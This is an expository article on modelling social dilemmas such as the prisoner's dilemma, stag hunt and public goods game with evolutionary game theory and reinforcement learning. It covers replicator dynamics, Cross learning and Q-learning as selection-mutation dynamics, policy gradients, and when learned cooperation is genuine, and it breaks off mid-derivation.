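# Modelling social dilemmas with evolutionary game theory and reinforcement learning

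## What is a social dilemma, and how do the two methods describe it?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, or risks a loss by cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate. Examples include fishing crews that share a fish stock, countries that share an atmosphere, and residents who pay for a public health service. The agents may be people, animals, firms or computer programs, as long as each agent's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own.

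Two kinds of mathematical model describe how behaviour changes in social dilemmas. Evolutionary game theory comes from biology and models a population, in which a strategy spreads when the agents who use it do well and others inherit or copy it. Reinforcement learning comes from psychology and computer science and models a single agent, which tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards those that earned more reward. Researchers now often combine the two methods because each supplies something the other lacks.

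### Five games

In game theory, a game is a list of the actions each player can take, with a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 (the temptation payoff) and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting therefore earns a player more whatever the partner does, with 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. But if both players follow this reasoning, each earns 1 when they could have earned 3. Players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, which is still less than 3. Game theorists usually make it part of the definition that taking turns earns less than mutual cooperation, so that steady mutual cooperation is the best the pair can do.

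A player has two possible motives to defect here, which Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024) call greed and fear in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*. A greedy player defects to get more than mutual cooperation would give, and a fearful one defects to avoid being the lone cooperator. Other games have one motive without the other. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can settle for a hare. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, so there is no greed, but there is fear, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone does worst.

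Hawk-dove, also called chicken or the snowdrift game, has greed without fear. Two animals want the same resource; a hawk fights for it and a dove shares or gives way. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the payoffs depend on the value of the resource and the harm from an injury. If these are 4 and 6, two doves get 2 each, a hawk gets all 4 against a dove, and two hawks average (4 − 6)/2 = −1 each. Exploiting a dove is tempting, but against a hawk it is better to yield and get nothing than to fight.

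| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Fear |
| Hawk-dove (dove = cooperate) | 2 | 0 | 4 | −1 | Greed |
| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 | Greed and fear |

Under an older definition by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, a game was a social dilemma only if defecting was the better choice whatever the other players did. That would exclude the stag hunt and hawk-dove. Much of the literature, including Fatima and colleagues, now uses the wider definition.

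The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with simpler arithmetic. A cooperator gives up c to give the partner a larger benefit b, and a defector gives up nothing. Defecting therefore gains a player c whether the partner cooperates or defects, whereas in the version with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Because the gain is constant in the donation game, many calculations can be done by hand.

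The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of n players can put one unit into a common pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets back only r/n from their own unit, so contributing is a personal loss when r is below n, even though the group gains whenever r is above 1. With four players and r = 2, each player gains 1 unit if everyone contributes. If one player free-rides while the other three contribute, the free-rider gains 1.5 and the others gain 0.5 each. With two players, this is the donation game, since contributing gives the partner r/2 and leaves the giver with a net loss of 1 − r/2.

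### Evolutionary game theory

Classical game theory predicts behaviour by working out what fully rational players would choose if each knew the others were rational too. For the stag hunt, it gives two solutions without randomised choices, everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare, but doesn't explain how a group would reach either. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, add that this reasoning tends towards an infinite regress, in which A thinks about B, who is thinking about A.

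The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price got round this in the early 1970s by removing the reasoning. Their agents are born with a strategy rather than choosing one. Payoff becomes fitness, meaning reproductive success, so strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves. The idea had precursors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with one of them, Ronald Fisher's argument that the rarer sex has higher fitness, so the sex ratio settles at equal numbers. Evolution resembles a game because the fitness of a trait depends on which traits are already common. The same mathematics can also describe cultural change, in which agents copy the behaviour of those with higher payoffs. Most models of human cooperation use this cultural interpretation.

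Maynard Smith and Price's central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a rare alternative cannot displace once nearly everyone plays it. Suppose a few mutants who play M enter a population that plays S. Almost every opponent plays S, so S is stable if it earns more against S than M does. If the two earn the same against S, then S must earn more against M than M does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is stable because a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while they earn 1 from each other. Cooperation is not stable, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 5 while they earn 3 from each other. In the stag hunt, both actions are stable. In hawk-dove, neither action is stable, but playing hawk with probability 2/3 is. Hawk and dove earn the same against this strategy, and it earns more against hawks than hawks do and more against doves than doves do.

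This is a static test, and it gives no path. The replicator equation supplies one:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, πᵢ is the average payoff of those agents, and π̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share grows if it earns more than the average, and it grows faster when the difference is larger or when more agents already play it. The equation assumes an infinite population in which any two agents are equally likely to meet. It does not include mutation, so a strategy that dies out cannot return.

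If 80% of the population in the prisoner's dilemma above cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator 80% of the time and earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average. A defector earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. The population average is 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 2.76, so the share of cooperators changes at a rate of 0.8 × (2.4 − 2.76) = −0.288. After a short step of 0.1 time units, the share is 0.8 − 0.0288, or about 77%. Repeating the calculation from there gives a rate of −0.313 and a share of 74%. Over these two steps, the average payoff falls from 2.76 to 2.72 and then to 2.67. It keeps falling towards 1, the payoff when everyone defects, even though defectors always earn more than cooperators.

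In the table's stag hunt, the two actions earn the same when exactly half the population hunts stag. Stag hunters take over if they start above one half and disappear if they start below it. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction. In hawk-dove, the population settles at one third doves from any mixed start. Traulsen and Hauert list one remaining case, neutrality, in which both strategies always earn the same and their shares do not change.

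Real populations are finite, so chance affects which strategies spread. The Moran process, borrowed from population genetics, models this by replacing one agent at a time. Each step draws one agent with a probability proportional to its fitness, adds an identical copy of it, and removes an agent drawn at random. Fitness is usually 1 − w + w × payoff, where w, the intensity of selection, runs from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (fitness equals payoff). *Evolutionary games on graphs* observes that this biological process amounts to a kind of imitation, because in effect one agent replaces its strategy with another's.

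In the Fermi rule the imitation is explicit. Draw two agents at random; the first copies the second with probability

1 / (1 + exp((own payoff − other's payoff)/T))

*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) calls T a temperature, by analogy with physics, and uses it to set the balance between selection and chance. In the population with 80% cooperators, a cooperator earning 2.4 who looks at a defector earning 4.2 switches to defection with probability 86% at T = 1 and 54% at T = 10. A defector who looks at a cooperator switches to cooperation with probability 14% at T = 1 and 46% at T = 10, so agents sometimes switch to the strategy that earns less.

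Because of such accidents, the question for a finite population is how likely a single mutant is to take over completely. This is its fixation probability. Let gⱼ be the chance that the number of mutants falls from j to j − 1, divided by the chance that it rises to j + 1. Traulsen and Hauert derive the probability for a single mutant among N agents as

1 / (1 + g₁ + g₁g₂ + …), where the last term is the product of all N − 1 ratios.

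If the mutation makes no difference to fitness, every ratio is 1 and the probability of taking over is 1/N, the benchmark for measuring the effect of selection. Consider a donation game with ten agents, b = 3, c = 1, T = 10 and the Fermi rule. A defector's average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by 1⅓. The defector saves the cost of 1 and gains another ⅓ because no agent meets itself, so a defector has one more cooperator among its possible partners. The formula then gives a lone cooperator a 5% chance of taking over and a lone defector 17%, compared with the benchmark of 10%. If mutations are rare, the population spends roughly 23% of its time in full cooperation, because selection this weak is often outweighed by chance. At lower temperatures that figure falls towards zero.

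### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. It inherits nothing and need not observe anyone else. Psychologists knew this kind of learning as the law of effect long before computer scientists turned it into algorithms. The standard textbook is now Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*. Game theorists' term "strategy" corresponds to "policy" in reinforcement learning, meaning a rule that gives a probability for each action. These probabilities often depend on the state, which is whatever the agent perceives of its situation. In a repeated game, the state might be both players' previous actions.

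The most common algorithm in this literature is Q-learning. For each action in each state the agent keeps a Q-value, a running estimate of the reward that the action will bring, later rewards included. After every round it moves one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how much each new experience changes the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future reward. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the reward from the current round.

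Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. Both players cooperated last time, and in that state its Q-values are 24 for cooperating and 20 for defecting. It tries defecting while its partner cooperates, and earns the temptation payoff of 5, the highest in the game. But in the next state, where it has just exploited its partner, the best Q-value is only 14. The new evidence is 5 + 0.9 × 14 = 17.6, so the Q-value for defecting falls to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 17.6 = 19.52, even though defecting has just earned the highest payoff. The imitation rules above cannot produce this effect because they compare only what agents are earning now.

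The agent sometimes defected even though cooperating had the higher value, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value never finds out whether its other estimates are wrong. Exploration has two standard forms. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it takes the lower-valued one 5% of the time, however low its Q-value. The softmax or Boltzmann rule makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/T), so clearly inferior actions become rare. With Q-values of 24 for cooperating and 19.52 for defecting, the agent defects about 1% of the time at T = 1 and 29% at T = 5. With two actions, the softmax rule has the same formula as the Fermi rule, except that the agent compares its own two Q-values instead of comparing its payoff with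 a neighbour's.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises expected reward, instead of choosing actions by their estimated value. In the simplest version, the agent holds a numerical preference for each action, turns these preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula, and compares each reward with its average reward so far. If the reward is above average, the preference for the chosen action rises and the others fall. For example, consider an agent that is equally likely to cooperate or defect and whose rewards have averaged 2. If it defects and earns 5, a learning rate of 0.1 raises its chance of defecting next time from 50% to 57%.

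Q-learning is proven to converge to the best policy when a single agent learns in a stable environment. Fatima and colleagues point out that the proof no longer applies with several learners, because each agent's environment includes the others, which change as they learn. This causes much of the difficulty in the subject.

### Why join them

Imitation looks like a modest assumption, but it requires a good deal. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, note that agents must be able to see both the strategies and the success of others, and must share the same standard of success. A firm can watch a rival's prices without seeing its profits. And what pays for a rich country may ruin a poor one. (Whether people in fact imitate is an empirical matter, and a disputed one.)

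*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) shows that copying others can lead players to free-ride even when they would earn more by contributing. In a public goods game with four players and r = 6, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to its giver, so every player does better by contributing. If three players contribute one unit each, everyone receives a share of 4.5. The contributors are left with 3.5 after subtracting their contribution, while the free-rider keeps the full 4.5 but would earn 5 by contributing too. An agent that compares its payoff with others' would still favour copying the free-rider, because 4.5 is more than 3.5. Under the Fermi rule, the value of r has no effect, because everyone receives the same share and the difference between any two players' payoffs depends only on what they contributed.

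From this they prove a general limit. If every defector out-earns every cooperator whenever both are present, then under the Moran process, the Fermi rule and similar rules, cooperation cannot average more than one half in the long run. The proof starts from an imaginary population in which everyone earns the same, so that with unbiased mutation each action has an average share of one half. If defectors earn more, every step towards cooperation becomes less likely and every step towards defection more likely, so average cooperation can only fall. Cooperation can exceed the limit under rules by which agents consult their own payoffs, such as introspection dynamics, in which an agent compares what it earns with what it would have earned by acting otherwise.

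This is strong evidence that imitation is the wrong model for agents who can work out their own interests. But when r is below n, an agent that looks at its own payoffs also finds that it earns more by defecting, so introspection does not necessarily solve social dilemmas. The condition on payoffs fails in many networks, where cooperators who cluster together can earn more than the defectors around them.

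A reinforcement learner does not need to observe others' payoffs, or to know in advance the counterfactual payoff that introspection uses, because it learns the payoff of an action by trying it. In practice, results vary from run to run, large simulations take a lot of computing time, and with many adjustable settings it can be hard to tell which of them produced the reported cooperation. Agent-based models, which simulate each agent separately with its own rules and let collective behaviour arise from their interactions, have long drawn the same complaint. Because such models can include almost anything, critics object that the modeller's choice of rules determines the result. Barfuss and colleagues regard a simulation of many reinforcement learners as an agent-based model in which the agents work out their behaviour for themselves. This removes some of the arbitrariness, but the modeller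 still has to choose the learning algorithm and its settings.

The paper proposes applying the mathematics of evolutionary game theory to reinforcement learning agents. Evolutionary game theorists, and complex systems researchers more broadly, have tools for finding every resting point of a system, its basins of attraction, and the thresholds at which a small change in conditions shifts it from one outcome to another. If a noisy learning algorithm can be replaced with an equation for its average behaviour, these tools also work on learners, with little computation. The paper is a research agenda with one small worked example, a public goods game in which defection can cause ecological collapse, and it leaves open which details of an algorithm matter for the collective outcome. It also acknowledges that averaging may discard something important, since randomness in learning can affect whether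 cooperation emerges.

### What a more realistic agent involves

Adding learning is one step towards realism, but it requires the modeller to decide what the agent perceives, which imitation models can avoid. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, stress that the modeller is free to define this information, called the state, and that the choice matters. An agent that remembers only its own last action cannot respond to what its partner did, but tracking everything may take more memory and experience than any real person has.

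Diversity among agents makes a population harder to model. When twenty agents are identical, the model only needs to track how many of them cooperate, which has 21 possible values. Once they differ in wealth or ability, it must track which ones cooperate, and there are 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible combinations. Foster and colleagues limit their main parameter sweep to at most eight players and simulate larger populations directly.

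The replicator equation pairs every agent with the population average, whereas on a network each agent interacts with a few neighbours and may also learn from them. Modelling a changing environment requires a stochastic game, which has several states and lets the players' actions affect which state comes next. For example, overfishing today means a smaller catch for everybody next year.

The other games in this section offer cooperation as a ready-made option. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation is a long course of action, such as harvesting slowly enough for a resource to regrow, and agents have to discover how to do it before they can choose it. These models usually need neural networks and heavy simulation, which puts them furthest from the exact results of evolutionary game theory.

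## In what sense does a single learner behave like an evolving population?

If an agent chooses at random between cooperating and defecting, its probability of cooperating corresponds to the share of cooperators in a population. Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that the two follow the same path under a simple learning rule, in the limit of slow learning. This is not obvious, because the share changes as agents copy or inherit strategies, while the probability changes as a single agent responds to its own rewards.

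### Cross learning

The rule comes from a psychological theory of the 1950s, and researchers now call it Cross learning. The agent keeps no Q-values. It holds a probability x for each action, picks an action accordingly, and receives a payoff u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then shifts its policy towards the action it has just taken:

chosen action: new x = x + αu(1 − x)

every other action: new x = x − αux

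A payoff of 0 leaves the policy unchanged. Any positive payoff makes the chosen action more likely, even if another action would have earned more. The rule can still favour better actions, because larger payoffs move the policy further.

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, divided by 5 to fit the scale. Each cooperates with probability 0.8, and α is 0.1.

| Agent | Partner | Chance | Payoff | Agent's new probability of cooperating |
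|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 64% | 0.6 | 0.812 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 16% | 0 | 0.800 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 16% | 1 | 0.720 |
| Defects | Defects | 4% | 0.2 | 0.784 |

The most likely result is a small rise in cooperation, but the average change over the four rows is a fall of 0.00576. The replicator equation gave a rate of −0.288 for a population with 80% cooperators. Dividing that rate by 5 for the payoff scale and multiplying by α gives the same average change, −0.00576.

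The match is exact for any game. Let πᵢ be the expected payoff of action i against the partner's current policy. With probability xᵢ the agent takes action i, and xᵢ rises by απᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it takes another action j, and xᵢ falls by απⱼxᵢ on average. Adding these up gives

expected change in xᵢ = αxᵢ[(1 − xᵢ)πᵢ − (sum of xⱼπⱼ over the other actions)]

With the term −xᵢπᵢ included, the sum covers every action and equals the agent's average payoff π̄. The result is αxᵢ(πᵢ − π̄), the replicator equation multiplied by the learning rate α.

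This is the average step, and single steps are noisy. In the example, the standard deviation of one step is 0.033, nearly six times the average movement. Ten steps move the policy by about −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. At α = 0.001, the agent needs a thousand steps to cover the same distance, but the noise largely cancels and the standard deviation falls to about 0.01. As α approaches zero, with time measured in units of 1/α steps, the noise vanishes and the policy follows the replicator equation. When both players learn, each player's policy follows its own equation, with payoffs that depend on the other player's policy. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin also derived the replicator equation as the limit of a model of biological evolution.

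*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the theorem for paths over any fixed, finite stretch of time. At a given learning rate, the paths can differ in the long run. If a Cross learner's partner always cooperates, and defecting earns 1 while cooperating earns 0.6, the replicator equation leads to certain defection. But each act of cooperation makes the next one more likely, and a learner that starts at 80% cooperation with α = 0.1 has a 3% chance of never defecting. At α = 0.01, the chance is below one in a trillion. Ianni (2011) objects to the Cross model for this kind of failure, because a learning theory should at least guarantee that players are led to an equilibrium action when every alternative earns less.

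### Q-learning and mutation

A Cross learner stops experimenting as its policy becomes certain, but a Q-learner that uses the softmax rule keeps experimenting as long as its temperature T is above zero. This continued experimentation adds a term to the equation.

The derivation assumes a game with one state and no weight on future reward, so each Q-value simply tracks an action's payoff. If the agent averages over many rounds between updates, Qᵢ changes at the rate α(πᵢ − Qᵢ). Under the softmax rule, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values:

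ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/T

The left side therefore changes at the rate (α/T)[(πᵢ − πⱼ) − (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)]. Replacing Qᵢ − Qⱼ with T ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) removes the Q-values altogether. With time measured in units of T/α, the result for any number of actions is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) − Txᵢ(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)

*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) and *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003) both derive an equation of this form. The equation describes ordinary Q-learning only approximately, because ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the action it has just taken.

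The part without T is the replicator equation, which biologists would call selection. The part with T compares the logarithm of an action's probability with the average logarithm. For a rare action, this logarithm is far below the average, so the action becomes more likely, while common actions become less likely. On its own, this exploration term would make all actions equally likely. Mutation has a similar effect on a population, because it keeps producing types that selection would eliminate.

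Tuyls and colleagues compared exploration to mutation, but this parallel is looser than the one for selection. Galstyan (2009), in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning*, notes that the exploration term has no direct analogue in population biology. In the usual model of mutation, a fixed fraction of each type turns into other types, which can bring back a type that has died out. The exploration term is proportional to xᵢ, the probability of action i, so it cannot revive an action whose probability is exactly zero. It does keep a positive probability from reaching zero, because its effect relative to xᵢ grows without limit as xᵢ shrinks.

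Sato and Crutchfield derived the term differently, from agents that add up the rewards from each action and gradually forget old ones. The term's strength depends on the rate of forgetting. An agent with perfect memory follows the plain replicator equation, accumulating evidence for the better action until it is practically certain. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) uses the same equations with memory loss. A modeller can therefore interpret the term as either deliberate experimentation or poor memory, and cannot tell which from the path of the policy alone.

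### The prisoner's dilemma at different temperatures

If the partner cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns 3y on average and defecting earns 5y + (1 − y) = 1 + 4y. Defection's advantage is therefore 1 + y. For two actions the equation simplifies to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[−(1 + y) − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

When two identical learners each cooperate 80% of the time at T = 1, selection contributes −0.29 and exploration −0.22, because 80% is also above the even split that exploration favours. At 10% cooperation the terms oppose each other: selection contributes −0.10 and exploration +0.20, so cooperation rises. The two balance where

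ln(x/(1 − x)) = −(1 + x)/T

At T = 1 the solution is x ≈ 0.227. Both learners go on cooperating 23% of the time, although defecting is always better.

| Temperature | Cooperation at rest | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.29 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.63 |
| 2 | 34% | 1.90 |
| 10 | 46% | 2.18 |

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) showed in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that Boltzmann Q-learning has a single resting point in the prisoner's dilemma at any positive temperature T, so the starting policies do not matter in the long run. Cooperation at that point tends to 0% as T falls and to 50% as T rises.

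Economists call such a resting point a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses by the softmax rule, using the true expected payoffs against the other player's policy. As T approaches zero, it approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. The learners in the table earn more as they become more random, because each benefits when the other explores. But neither has an incentive to explore, since at T = 1 a learner that switched to constant defection would earn 1.91 instead of 1.63. The learners also cannot reciprocate, because they don't remember their partner's last move. They cooperate only because they explore, so their cooperation does not solve the dilemma.

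In games with several equilibria, temperature can also determine which outcomes exist. Kianercy and Galstyan's stag hunt gives 6 to each of two stag hunters and 0 to a lone one. A hare hunter earns 3 beside a stag hunter and 2 beside another hare hunter. At T = 0.5 there are two stable resting points, and at the one near hare, the hunters choose stag only 2% of the time. If T rises above about 0.73, the hare point disappears and the pair moves to stag. If T then returns to 0.5, they keep choosing stag more than 99% of the time. In *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017) propose using this effect, known as hysteresis, to move a system permanently to a better equilibrium with a temporary change in exploration. The method works here because stag earns more than hare against a partner who chooses at random (3 against 2.5). In stag hunts where hare earns more against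 such a partner, the same temporary rise in temperature can move a pair from stag to hare.

### Policy gradients

Let θᵢ be a policy-gradient agent's preference for action i. The agent's expected payoff is π̄. Raising θᵢ slightly makes action i more likely and the others less so, and π̄ changes by xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) per unit of θᵢ. The agent moves each preference in proportion to that slope:

dθᵢ/dt = αxᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

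The right-hand side has the replicator form, as Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, point out. But it describes the preferences, and the probabilities depend on those through the softmax formula. With two actions, let Δ be the payoff advantage of cooperating. The two preferences move apart at the rate 2αx(1 − x)Δ, and each unit of difference between them changes x at the rate x(1 − x). Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, accordingly obtain

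dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)²Δ

The replicator equation has x(1 − x)Δ instead. Both expressions have the same sign, so a single learner moves in the same direction under either, but when α = 1 its speed under the policy gradient is 2x(1 − x) times its speed under the replicator equation. This factor is one half at x = 0.5 and about one fiftieth at x = 0.01 or 0.99. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two identical learners take 2.5 units of time to fall from 99% to 50% cooperation under the replicator equation and about 28 under the policy gradient.

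This slowness near certainty harms performance in practice. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues tested it in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) using matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and, in this case, the learner wins if the coins match. Its opponent showed heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails afterwards. The learner also had a third action that forfeited the round. By the time the opponent switched, the learner had almost abandoned tails, and it recovered so slowly that its shortfall against the best fixed action grew in proportion to the length of the game. For Hedge, an algorithm whose continuous-time limit is the replicator equation, the shortfall stayed constant. Hennes and colleagues repaired the policy gradient with a one-line change that removed the extra factor of xᵢ from the preference update. Natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a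 step by how much the policy changes, also recovers the replicator equation, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes.

With two learners, the difference in speed can change the outcome. In the earlier stag hunt with payoffs 6, 0, 3 and 2 and no exploration, imagine that one player starts by hunting stag 90% of the time and the other 4%. The 4% player gains by switching to stag and the 90% player gains by switching to hare, so the result depends on who adapts first. Under the replicator equation, the 4% player adapts first and both end up hunting stag. The policy gradient slows the 4% player more than the 90% player, so the 90% player adapts first and both end up hunting hare. A basin of attraction calculated from the replicator equation can therefore be wrong for policy-gradient learners, even though the resting points are the same.

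### One learner is one population

Garrido-Merchán pairs a strategy's share of the population with the probability of an action, and the strategy's fitness with the action's value. The other rows of this table follow from the equations above:

| Evolving population | Single learner |
|---|---|
| Share of agents with a strategy | Probability of an action |
| Fitness of a strategy | Expected payoff of an action |
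| Average fitness | Expected payoff of the policy |
| Mutation | Exploration |
| A second population that it plays against | The other learner |

An agent that cooperates 30% of the time thus corresponds to a population in which 30% always cooperate and 70% always defect. A random member of that population is as likely to cooperate as the agent is. Börgers and Sarin saw their theorem as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory, since the field's central equation can describe an individual who has no offspring and no one to imitate.

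The last row of the table matters most for social dilemmas, because the population that matches a learner is imaginary, not the group it plays in. Learning and imitation can therefore lead to different behaviour even though they share an equation. In Foster and colleagues' public goods game with four players and r = 6, players who copy whoever earns more in their own group drift towards free-riding, while a Cross learner drifts towards contributing because contributing earns it 0.5 more whatever the others do. In the corresponding imaginary population, contributors and free-riders all face the same three partners, so contributors have higher fitness.

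Two learners correspond to two populations that play against each other, which also changes the outcome in hawk-dove. With a resource worth 4 and an injury of 6, one population that plays against itself settles at one third doves. For two learners, this mixture is unstable. If one plays dove slightly more often, the other gains by playing hawk, which makes dove still more attractive to the first. Without exploration, one learner becomes a hawk and the other a dove. At T = 0.5 they still split the roles, with one playing dove 85% of the time and the other 4%. At T = 1 exploration is strong enough to prevent the split, and both play dove 43% of the time.

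*Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* (Bauer, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) cites the general result behind this. When separate populations play each other, the replicator equation cannot have a mixed-action resting point that attracts every nearby path. Cross learners therefore cannot reliably learn an equilibrium that requires them to randomise.

### Cycles and chaos

Some games have only mixed equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, because an opponent can exploit any predictable preference. Under the replicator equation, the policy circles this point without getting closer. Garrido-Merchán simulated a population with starting shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The product of the three shares should stay constant, and it changed by about 0.015% over 50,000 small steps. The average payoff was zero throughout, so a graph of rewards would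 have been flat, which researchers often take as a sign that learning has finished.

The average policy over many circuits does approach the equilibrium, and some algorithms rely on that. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025) point out in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* that such an average adapts slowly when the game changes, because it still includes old experience. If the payoffs change after 3,000 steps, the learner needs another 27,000 steps to reduce the error from the old average to a tenth of its original size.

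With two learners, changes in their policies can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting policies grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. Sato and Crutchfield studied two learners with perfect memory in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a tie gave one player a payoff of 0.5 and the other −0.5. Some starting policies led to regular motion and others to chaos.

Exploration can stop this, and for two players with two actions each, any positive temperature is enough. Suppose we plot each player's ln(x/(1 − x)) on one axis of a plane and follow every point in some region as the players learn. The region's area stays constant without exploration, but shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the two temperatures when the players explore. Cycles are then impossible, because the region inside a closed cycle would always map onto itself and its area could not shrink.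 Kianercy and Galstyan used this argument to conclude that such learners always reach a resting point, and Yang and colleagues later proved this formally. In matching pennies, for example, learners circle the equilibrium at T = 0 and spiral into it at any higher temperature.

The argument fails with three actions, because describing the two policies then takes four dimensions, and a shrinking volume in four dimensions can still contain a cycle or a chaotic path. When Sato and Crutchfield gave their learners a slight tendency to forget, a tie payoff of 0.5 for one player and 0.025 for the other produced a repeating cycle. Changing 0.025 to −0.365 produced chaos, so a little exploration evidently does not always make the policies converge.

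The amount of exploration learners need to converge depends on the game. Any positive temperature is enough in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, a result that *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) helped to establish. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) studied randomly drawn competitive games that were not zero-sum. Learners needed more exploration to converge the further the payoffs were from zero-sum, and the amount also depended on how many neighbours each learner had. They derived the boundary between stable and unstable learning for games with very many actions, but simulations of smaller games agreed with it.

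Raising the temperature stabilises learning but also moves the resting point further from the Nash equilibrium. Bauer and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added a small mutation term to Cross learning. In zero-sum games, their learners repeatedly returned to the neighbourhood of a mixed equilibrium, which plain Cross learners cannot do reliably. With weaker mutation, they came closer to the equilibrium but took longer to get there.

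## When is learned cooperation real, and when is it a by-product of the algorithm?

Simulated Q-learners sometimes cooperate in games where defecting earns more in any single round. Their cooperation is real if an agent that switched to defection would earn less in the long run, given how its partners respond. But an agent may also cooperate when defecting would earn it more in the long run, because the algorithm has left it with a wrong estimate of the value of defecting. A graph of the cooperation rate can look the same in both cases.

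### The missing factor

According to the standard equation for softmax Q-learning, two learners in the prisoner's dilemma soon settle at a low rate of cooperation, 23% at T = 1, wherever they start. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows that ordinary Q-learners can behave differently, and attributes this to the equation's unstated assumption that a learner updates every Q-value in every round. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the Q-value of the action it has just taken, so if it cooperates 99% of the time, it updates its estimate for cooperating 99 times as often as its estimate for defecting.

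Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls had noticed the mismatch in 2010, but later papers, including Kianercy and Galstyan's, used the equation without mentioning the mismatch. Kaisers and Tuyls changed the algorithm to fit the equation. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning multiplies the learning rate by β/x, where x is the probability of the chosen action and β is a small constant. With β = 0.05, an action that the agent takes 90% of the time gets a multiplier of 0.056, and one that it takes 10% of the time gets 0.5. Over many rounds, the estimates for the two actions move at the same pace. The multiplier cannot exceed 1, so the correction is incomplete for actions with a probability below β.

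Large-batch Q-learning also fits the equation. The agent plays many rounds with a fixed policy, averages what each action earned, and then updates every action it tried. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) lets the batch grow to infinity, so that every action occurs in it and chance averages out. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (Barfuss, 2020) compares this unlimited memory to the infinite population of evolutionary game theory. In practice, the algorithm matches the equation well with batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not with smaller ones.

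For ordinary Q-learning, Goll and colleagues put the update frequency back into the model:

expected change in Qᵢ = αxᵢ(πᵢ + γ × best Q − Qᵢ)

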